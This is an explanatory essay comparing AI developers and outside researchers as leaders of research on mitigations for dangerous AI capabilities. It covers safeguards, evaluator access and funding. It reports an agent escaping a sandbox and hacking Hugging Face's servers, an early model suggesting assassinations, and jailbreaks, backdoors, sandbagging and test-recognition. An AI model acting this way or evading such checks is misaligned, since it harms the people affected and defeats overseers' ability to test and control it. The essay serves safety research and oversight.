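# Who should lead research on mitigations for dangerous AI capabilities: developers or outside actors

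## What mitigations are and what leading the research means

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from the most harmful things that advanced AI systems can do. It can be a change to the model itself, to the software around the model, to the rules about who may use it or to society at large. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, do much of the research on mitigations. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all train them. Outside actors do the rest of the research. These are universities, nonprofits, independent evaluators and government institutes, none of which trains frontier models for sale. People disagree about which group should lead, and the answer depends a good deal on which mitigation and which part of the research they have in mind.

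### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm. In biology, the usual example is helping someone make a weapon. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a user who wants to learn how to build a bioweapon from a chatbot whose developer doesn't want it to help. In computer security, the worry is that a model could enable a sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

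Loss of control covers cases where an AI causes harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. It then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agent used ordinary hacking skills, but no person wanted the break-in. Training a model to refuse hackers' requests does little to stop an agent that acts without such a request.

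A model can also have a capability that its customers never see. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who tried the early version. He played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Researchers use models without refusal training, called helpful-only models, to measure what a system can do when it doesn't refuse.

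### Families of mitigation

A developer can intervene earliest by filtering the training data, for instance to remove documents on weapons development. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of industry practice, lists two difficulties. The biology that would help someone modify a pathogen is also needed to develop vaccines, so a thorough filter would make the model much less useful to legitimate scientists. A model may also piece together a dangerous method from harmless sources that the filter let through.

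Developers also train models to refuse. They collect examples of good refusals, such as declining to give bomb-making instructions, and train the model to imitate them. Or they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one. The knowledge stays in the model, so a user may still get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies anyway. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can also sometimes undo the refusals altogether.

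For that reason developers put classifiers around the model. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that scores text for signs of danger. It can check an answer while the main model is still producing it and stop the answer if it starts to include instructions for a weapon. A probe is a type of classifier that uses less computing power and looks for warning patterns in the model's internal calculations. Developers also use slower monitoring, in which staff review flagged conversations. A patient user can sometimes get past classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Refusal training and classifiers are both safeguards, which are mitigations that a developer applies to a model or its service to stop misuse.

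Limits on access restrict who can use a model. A developer might let only verified medical researchers use a version that talks more freely about pathogens, for vaccine work. The Frontier Model Forum puts restrictions on the model itself in the same category, such as limits on its network access or a rule that a person must approve code before it runs. The sandbox that failed in July was this kind of restriction.

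These mitigations all depend on the developer keeping control of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so a thief could train away its refusals and run it without a classifier. The mitigation for theft is information security, which means storing the weights where few employees and no outsiders can copy them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that eleven companies' published safety policies cover information security. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so they give up this protection, along with control over who uses the model and with what filter.

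Alignment means making an AI system act as its developer intends. It overlaps with refusal training, since a developer normally intends its chatbot to refuse to help poison someone, but it also covers other behavior. For example, an aligned agent would stay within its assigned task even when breaking into someone else's server would get it a better score. Alignment is hard to check because a model may learn a goal other than the intended one and still do well in training, or behave well in training to avoid being changed. The Forum concedes that the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well alignment techniques work.

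Defences in society are meant to limit harm when earlier mitigations have failed. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences, so that a person who has talked a model into giving instructions still cannot easily buy the material. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens is another example. The Forum accepts that developers will often not be the main actor in this area. A university group can work on DNA screening without access to a frontier model, whereas only Anthropic can filter the data it trains on.

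Developers combine these measures because each can fail. Most large developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that calls for stronger mitigations when a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability, known as capability thresholds. Some developers have begun to explain in writing why they consider the risk that remains after mitigation (residual risk) low enough, as Anthropic did for its Claude 4 models. A structured argument of this kind, with supporting evidence, is called a safety case.

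### The actors

Developers build the models, hold the weights and decide when to release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, as are Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. The Forum's stated tasks are to identify best practices, advance research and help companies, governments and academics share information. It trains no models, but it would be odd to call it an outsider. It also has a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund, and announced a new group of grantees in December 2025.

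The nonprofits include METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Some outside evaluators are commercial, such as Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture and has agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models. University researchers mostly do not answer to a developer, and some developers give selected academics privileged access for particular projects. Without such an arrangement, researchers have only black-box access, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs.

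Governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced AI and study its risks, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. These institutes and the nonprofits often examine the same model. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers for key risks, and said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model.

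### Four jobs that "leading" can mean

Leading research can mean setting its agenda, for example by deciding whether the next year's effort goes into better classifiers or into DNA screening. It can also mean doing the research, paying for it, or judging whether a given set of safeguards is good enough for a given model to go on sale. Someone who says that developers should lead because they have the models is probably thinking of doing the research. Someone who answers that no company should evaluate its own safeguards is thinking of judging the results, so the two may not disagree.

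METR's work at Anthropic shows how different organizations can do these jobs. Anthropic's staff build the safeguards on its Claude models. METR assesses the risk that remains and, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), will publish the results. METR also has a large part in setting the agenda for its own assessment. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*; its funders are private donors, foundations and public bodies, including UK AISI.

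METR can publish a verdict, but Anthropic still decides what to do about it. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility." That is a fair statement of accountability, but it also means that an outside judgement has only as much force as the developer, public opinion or the law gives it.

Other arrangements divide the jobs differently. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire, an outside firm that analyses models during training, will work inside OpenAI on research meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will not evaluate anyone.

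Experts seem to want outsiders to do some of the judging. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 measures. Third-party audits before release ranked near the top, with between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the area of risk, agreeing that they would be effective. The result should be discounted somewhat because about four-fifths of the respondents came from universities and nonprofits and only 7.9% from industry, and because the survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it.

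### The means and the stake

The case for developers starts with their safety teams, who know how the model works and how the company trained it, can study it long before the public sees it, and must install most of the mitigations anyway. They cannot simply publish some of what they know, because it would help attackers or competitors. Guest and colleagues add that companies already have strong reasons to pay for alignment, because it makes a model more useful as well as safer. A government or foundation that funds the same work may therefore only replace what a company would have done itself.

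The case against developers leading this research starts with what they stand to lose, since a finding that safeguards fall short can delay a product. The Forum, which comes closest to speaking for the industry, acknowledges that internal testing "may suffer from blind spots due to organizational biases". Guest and colleagues describe a subtler problem that they call the dangerous valley. No company would sell a very unruly model, but better alignment can make it tame enough to sell at a profit. The developer collects the revenue while other people bear much of the damage if something goes wrong, so a profitable sale may still leave society worse off. This can happen without anyone lying or cutting corners, because once the research has made the model profitable to sell, continuing it is less urgent for the developer than for everyone else.

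The developers' means are mainly a reason for them to do the research, and their stake is mainly a reason to doubt them as judges. Both matter to who should set the agenda. Their stake can also favour caution. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and wants a court to take away any profits from practices it alleges were risky. The prospect of losing profits gives developers a financial reason to adopt safeguards. Outsiders have interests too, and an evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access has some reason to be gentle. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

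The question became more pressing in 2026 because the Hugging Face break-in was not the only one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a wave of similar admissions afterwards, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, documents or staff. By November several researchers were complaining in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's programme fell well short of the promise. The July incident happened inside a developer during testing, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model could not have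 caught it.

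## Who has the researchers, the computing power and the money

The argument that developers should do the research assumes that they have most of the people and equipment it needs. They do have most of the equipment, but it's harder to tell whether they have most of the people, because the big developers don't publish the size of their safety teams and outsiders who try to count the staff disagree about whom to include.

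### Counting the researchers

On a narrow definition of the AI safety field, developers employ a small minority of its technical staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number of technical staff at about 600 full-time equivalents. Anthropic had 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, for a total of 90, or 15%. The UK AI Security Institute alone had 50. University groups had about 130, and nearly all the rest worked at nonprofits such as METR, with 31, or at small companies such as Goodfire, with 29. About 500 more people worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy, including only ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the list omits Anthropic's policy staff.

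These numbers are rough estimates. The author looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". For developers, the estimate covers only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the estimates for past years were higher than in a similar count from 2022, and suggested that the true present figure might be 50% to 100% higher. Part of that increase came from a cruder model, which assumes that every organization has had its present staff since its founding, so the increase is weaker evidence of an undercount than it appears.

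A wider definition gives the developers far more people. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell the columnist how many safety staff they had. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, therefore searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for staff doing safety-related work, and found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. It counted people who keep systems secure or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but gave no figures of their own.

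Anthropic has 40 safety researchers by the narrow definition and 119 by the wide one. Some of the difference must come from hiring, but most of it probably comes from the definition. If developers have the 373 researchers Glass.ai counted and outside actors have about 510, as the 2025 analysis implies, outsiders are still ahead by roughly 140. Developers may have that many more, since Anthropic says the estimate of 119 "materially understates" its safety staff. But the comparison already favors developers, because Glass.ai applied its wide definition only to them.

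The outside figure is probably too low as well, especially for universities. The 2025 analysis starts from a list of organizations known for AI safety, so it misses academics without a reputation in the field, such as a computer scientist who works on making classifiers harder to fool. People who think such counts understate academia's contribution argue that much of this ordinary research also applies to dangerous capabilities. Their opponents reply that alignment needs researchers who focus on it, because work done for other purposes tends to miss the hardest parts. The reply seems right about alignment but much less convincing about safeguards. A method that makes a classifier more robust is useful for blocking questions about pathogens even if its inventor had a different use in mind.

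The 2025 analysis also leaves out most of the people who work on defences in society. Neither of its lists includes SecureBio or the companies that screen DNA orders. The definition of a mitigation suggests that these people should count as mitigation researchers, and including them would make the developers' share even smaller.

Headcount is a poor guide to results. According to Mint, roughly a dozen people out of a workforce of about 4,000 did most of the DeepMind protein-folding research that led to a Nobel Prize.

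### Pay and the move into companies

AI researchers in general have been moving to companies for two decades. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 of them. By 2019 companies employed 68%, up from 48% in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

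Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to choose industry over academia. In 2015 dollars, top-1% earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap is also large below the top earners. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, put the average American computer science professor's pay at $113,000 a year and that of an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000.

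Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* suggests why the highest offers are so large. A slightly better model is worth a great deal when a billion people use it, and companies that believe they are in a race will pay heavily for anything that improves their chances. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recounts that Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. Epoch's explanation fits safety researchers less well, except where their work also improves the product, as alignment work often does. But most safety researchers could do other AI research, so a university or nonprofit that hopes to keep them still has to compete with those salaries.

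Industry tends to hire away the researchers universities most want to keep. Sanders and Schneier cite a model of these moves based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to leave in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Companies have also spent billions hiring the leading staff of start-ups without buying the start-ups. A small safety company could lose its researchers in the same way.

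The Becker Friedman Institute reports that researchers who move permanently to industry also publish 65% fewer papers a year and file 530% more patents, and that their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar academics who change jobs within academia. If safety researchers behave the same way, moving them into companies could slow the spread of mitigations, because a safeguard that one developer keeps to itself doesn't protect anyone else's models. It is very uncertain whether they do, because the study covers AI researchers of every kind, and the recent rise in moves came mainly from young people joining firms with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years of history. Those firms include Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which are too young.

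Academics who stay at universities have been earning a growing share of their income from second jobs. Some of those jobs are presumably with technology companies, in which case counting university researchers overstates how many are independent of the industry.

### The compute gap

Researchers also move to get computing power, which they need to run large experiments. Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. In the week that Princeton announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available for AI, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Academics with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre was among the exceptions, with over 10,000 H100s for academics to use.

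Those figures are two years old, and the gap between universities and companies has very probably widened since. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to Sanders and Schneier, who expected them to spend $650 billion in 2026 as they built more data centres.

How much outside researchers' lack of computing power matters depends on the mitigation. It matters most for research on filtering training data, because the cleanest test is to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare what each can do. Google spent almost $200 million on compute for a single model, Gemini Ultra, in 2023, and no university will pay for two training runs of that size for an experiment. An outsider can run the comparison on small models but can't be sure that the result will hold for large ones. Some alignment research has the same difficulty,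 since the behavior that worries people most may appear only in very capable models.

Refusal training is much cheaper to study. A researcher can download an open-weight model and retrain it on a handful of chips, and attacks that undo refusals with a few dozen examples cost even less. Looking for jailbreaks takes little more than an account with the developer. Classifiers and probes are usually small, and most of the expense comes when a developer runs them on every conversation. The cost of testing agents on long tasks falls in between, because the agent may run for hours. DNA screening needs hardly any of this kind of compute.

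Small outside teams can therefore do useful work on many mitigations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that had 15 researchers at the start of 2026, has found that even AI systems with superhuman abilities can have critical vulnerabilities, and it did not need a frontier developer's budget to do so. In an announcement about its own funding, FAR.AI says that findings like this have influenced safety practices at major developers.

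### What developers give to safety

A developer's computing power helps mitigation research only if its safety staff can use it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to safety research under a new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, as Mint recounts.

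The episode shows a risk of leaving research to developers because they have the resources. OpenAI could drop its promise without asking anyone, and outsiders had no good way to check how much compute the team received while it existed. A nonprofit that loses a grant can apply to another foundation, but a safety team inside a developer can get compute only from that developer.

None of the large developers seems to publish the share of compute that it now gives to safety. Glass.ai's estimate puts safety staff at a little over 3% of the workforce across the four companies. Anthropic objects that it builds safety into all its key teams. The objection has some merit, because the people who train a chatbot to answer well are often the same people who train it to refuse. But a company can claim almost any share on this basis, and nobody outside can show that it is wrong.

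Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to get around the secrecy by looking at what developers publish. An AI model classified the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 posts by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind as safety or non-safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic, contrary to what most people in the field would have guessed.

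Readers soon found problems with Finke's tally. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke's program did not search. Developers also keep most of the research that improves their best models to themselves, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. Google DeepMind, however, publishes many papers on other sciences, which makes safety's share look smaller. Finke adds that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to report difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but it bears more directly on the question than a tally of titles does.

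### The money outside the developers

Outside actors' funding looks tiny compared with what technology companies spend on AI. The amounts below cover different periods and purposes, so the comparison is only rough.

| Who has or spends the money | Sum | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | total since October 2023 | grants for independent safety and security research | Frontier Model Forum |
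| FAR.AI | over $30 million | commitments made in 2025 | its research, policy work, fellowships and events | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
| US government agencies | $1.5 billion | 2021 | academic AI research of all kinds | Klyman and colleagues |
| Google | almost $200 million | 2023 | compute for one model, Gemini Ultra | Klyman and colleagues |
| Meta | $250 million (reported offer) | over four years | one researcher | Sanders and Schneier |
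| Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $380 billion | 2025 | AI of all kinds | Sanders and Schneier |

The four companies in the last row spent as much on AI every 14 minutes in 2025 as the AI Safety Fund has ever had. The comparison is a little unfair, because hardly any of that spending was for safety. Developers don't publish how much they spend on safety alone, but a very rough guess is possible. If each of the 373 people in Glass.ai's estimate earned the $335,000 that Klyman and colleagues give for company researchers, their pay would come to about $125 million a year, not counting compute.

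That is about four times what FAR.AI raised in 2025, but it is within reach of philanthropists. Resolution's $160 million grant, for work on AI systems that carry out safety research, is larger, and public programmes such as the UK's Alignment Project add to the total. If the guess is roughly right, outside funders could pay for as many safety researchers as the developers do, but not for the same amount of compute.

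Some of the money for outside research comes from developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, have all supported the AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations, have also contributed, so the developers' share is smaller than the fund's headline figure of $10 million. The fund pays for independent research on developing frontier models responsibly and reducing their risks to public safety, and for work towards standard third-party evaluations. It has made two rounds of grants, the first starting in April 2024.

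The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, as an intermediary between the developers and the researchers they were paying. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum does not say in its description of the fund who picks the grantees. Even if the selection is fair, an applicant whose project might embarrass a Forum member now has to submit it to an organization which that member supports.

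A grantee with several funders is less exposed to pressure from any one of them. FAR.AI lists the AI Safety Fund, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its principal supporters. It argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that this variety helps it stay independent while it works with developers. A small university group whose only grant came from the AI Safety Fund would face more pressure.

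The Forum gives no figure for what remains in the AI Safety Fund, but it plans to spend the rest on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. That is a sensible way to use a small sum, but the funder decides beforehand which problems are urgent, so a body that the developers support sets much of the agenda for outside researchers.

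## What outside researchers can study with each level of access

Grants can pay for outside researchers' chips and salaries, but only a developer can give them access to the internals of its models. Which mitigations they can study depends largely on how much access the developer gives them.

### What each level allows

Anyone with an account has black-box access, which is enough to look for jailbreaks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many that outsiders found, including some that work by asking in a language that is rare in the model's training data.

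It is much harder to learn from outside why a request failed. The model may have refused, a classifier may have caught the prompt, or the website may have cut off the answer, and the user often can't tell which. Researchers need to know this to build a better classifier. Developers also change and retire their models, so a second team may not be able to repeat an experiment.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Researchers allowed to fine-tune a model can test whether it still refuses requests it was trained to refuse, and can look for abilities that refusal training has hidden. Some developers sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers, so these tests matter even if nobody steals the weights. Longpre and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training without being detected. With this level of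 access, a researcher sees only the retrained model's answers and has to guess what changed inside it.

With a helpful-only model, researchers don't have to remove the refusals themselves, and if the model can't answer a question about a virus, it probably lacks the knowledge. Comparing it with the released model also shows how much protection the safeguards give. But the helpful-only model was trained differently, so it isn't good evidence of how the released model would behave when nobody asks it to do harm.

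Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of this text from users. Evaluators want to read it because it may show that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The text can also omit what actually produced the answer, so finding no signs of sandbagging is weaker evidence than finding some.

With full access to the weights, called white-box access, researchers can observe the activations, the numbers that the model calculates on the way to an answer. They need the activations to build and evaluate probes. White-box access also lets them attack the model much more systematically, but they still can't tell which part of the training caused a flaw.

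To study how a dangerous capability arose, outside researchers need the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints show when the capability first appeared, and the data may show why. Researchers could also search the data for weapons documents that the filter missed, though testing a better filter would still require a second training run.

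Deployment logs record what users asked and how the safeguards responded. They are the best source for studying people who spread a harmful request over several accounts, and for counting how often a classifier blocks biologists' harmless requests. Outsiders hardly ever see these logs. Longpre and colleagues point out that chatbot answers aren't public, so researchers can't simply read them as they can public posts on social media. Users' privacy is a good reason for caution, but Meta has let academics study its social media data with the University of Michigan as an intermediary, and an AI developer could try the same.

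| Access | Mitigation research it allows | What stays out of reach | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | finding jailbreaks; testing the safeguards as a whole | which safeguard worked; failures nobody thought to test for | anyone with an account |
| Fine-tuning | whether refusals survive further training; hidden abilities | what changed inside the model | customers, for some models |
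| Helpful-only model | how dangerous the model is without refusals; how much the safeguards help | how the released model behaves unprompted | selected evaluators |
| Written reasoning | signs of deception or sandbagging | reasoning the model doesn't write down | selected evaluators |
| Weights and activations | probes, stronger attacks, study of the model's internal workings | which part of training caused a flaw | anyone, for open-weight models; almost no outsiders, for closed ones |
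| Checkpoints and training data | when and why a capability appeared; what the data filter missed | how real users misuse the model | selected evaluators, for some checkpoints; almost no outsiders, for the data |
| Deployment logs | misuse spread over many conversations; false alarms | misuse that nobody has yet tried | developers' own staff |

### Whether black-box access is enough

By early 2024 some developers had let outsiders audit their closed models, but as far as the public knew, the auditors had little more than black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such audits miss too much.

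Their main argument is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so an auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. No number of passed tests can show that a model has no flaws. For example, some models have a backdoor, which makes them misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

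An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that produce harmful answers. A program can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, then choose the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. This works best on images. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so for text the program uses approximations or alters the model's activations instead of the prompt. A model that still behaves well when its activations are altered has passed a harder test than one that has only resisted many prompts.

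Access to activations may also help researchers show that a model lacks a flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor could only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't pander. An auditor with access to the activations could train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, because its activations don't seem to represent them.

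The paper also recommends giving auditors information about how the model was developed. A developer that knows the auditor's questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who has seen the training methods and the developer's own test results can look for problems the developer didn't test for.

Casper and colleagues' case for greater access is convincing about alignment but less so about safeguards. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people writing prompts by hand, sometimes with a program's help, have produced some of the most effective attacks. They also concede that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect, so an auditor with a frontier model's weights in 2024 could not have certified much. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would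 benefit from the access they ask for.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any auditor. It argues that a black-box audit tests the actual system, works on any type of model, and is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The first two points are right, but the guarantee fails if a model can recognize a test. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research raised this worry about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a low rate of deception in testing. More prompts won't settle whether such a model is honest or just behaving well because it recognizes the test, but examining its reasoning or activations might.

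### A scheme for evaluators

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but the code doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can query the model before release, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version. They can read the written reasoning, switch the classifiers on and off, and see how well the filters perform. Access Level 2 adds unfiltered fine-tuning and the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, which allow more precise estimates from fewer answers. At Access Level 3, evaluators also get the activations, the classifiers themselves, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports.

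Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at every level of access, which, according to the code, is appropriate for most evaluations. With much less time, they can usually run only existing tests. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More documents would not have helped them much, because they would have had no time to use them.

Even Access Level 1 gives far more access than most outside researchers have. The scheme is meant for evaluators invited by a developer, so a professor with an ordinary account and an idea for a safeguard would get none of this access. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no outside evaluator had reached Access Level 3 by January 2026, because none had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators who now work inside the companies, with access to staff and internal documents, may see more.

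The paper argues that developers could already offer Access Level 2, since they have provided most of its parts at some point. OpenAI, for example, has previously let outsiders fine-tune models and see word probabilities. The argument seems right, although the paper acknowledges that other people may read the code differently.

### What developers give in practice

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside organizations received early versions of GPT-5. Those testing cybersecurity and biological risks could try models with and without safeguards, and several organizations could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice.

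The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI's sample contract treats anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have published reports after this review. Still, a tester who found that an unreleased model's safeguards did not work would need OpenAI's written approval to publish the finding.

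In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with access are independent only if they also control their priorities, methods and publications and can sustain their work. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. Teams that designed tests but depended on others for computing power, money or model access had at most partial independence. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests, but the finding still applies to anyone who works under OpenAI's contract.

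Researchers without a contract get much less access. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models, which they could use to build new tests or show in a controlled way how a model might cause serious harm. Applications closed on January 10, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a standing programme that offers up to $1,000 in credits for sending requests to OpenAI's models through its API. The credits work only on publicly available models. They expire after a year and OpenAI does not renew them, so the programme is poorly suited to following a problem from one model to the next.

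The OpenAI Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers API credits but no access to internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can therefore test whether one model catches another's mistakes, but they can't build a probe for a closed OpenAI model. The fellowship runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and provides a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors and optional desks in Berkeley. Each fellow should produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Topics include scalable mitigations and the oversight of agents.

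OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) raises the question of whether outside fellows can make up for the loss of such teams. Without internal access, they can hardly replace staff who could study the company's models during training.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have partial equivalents. Anthropic offers API credits for safety research, as Adan and colleagues mention. Google and Google DeepMind place students and fellows on their research teams for several months, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), though many work on topics other than safety. Joining a team probably gives researchers better access than API credits do, but they are hardly outsiders during those months.

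Government institutes have had the best access for studying safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with scores, details of how the safeguards fit together and lists of known weaknesses. That is close to what an outsider would need to improve a classifier as well as break it.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

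Researchers without access to a closed model's internals can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and study its activations, with no risk that a developer will close their account. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

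Four months is probably too low an estimate of open models' lag in some dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists research from October 2026 that put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis that compares public with private tests. But it warns that the companies hosting open models for private tests sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap on those tests look larger than it is.

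Open models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Outside researchers can start studying whether refusal training can prevent that kind of misuse without access to a closed model.

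Methods carry over best from open to closed models. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that a program found using an open model's weights. The finding that a little fine-tuning can undo refusals also applies to both kinds of model. Better techniques for building probes or filtering data will probably transfer too, but someone at the developer has to check.

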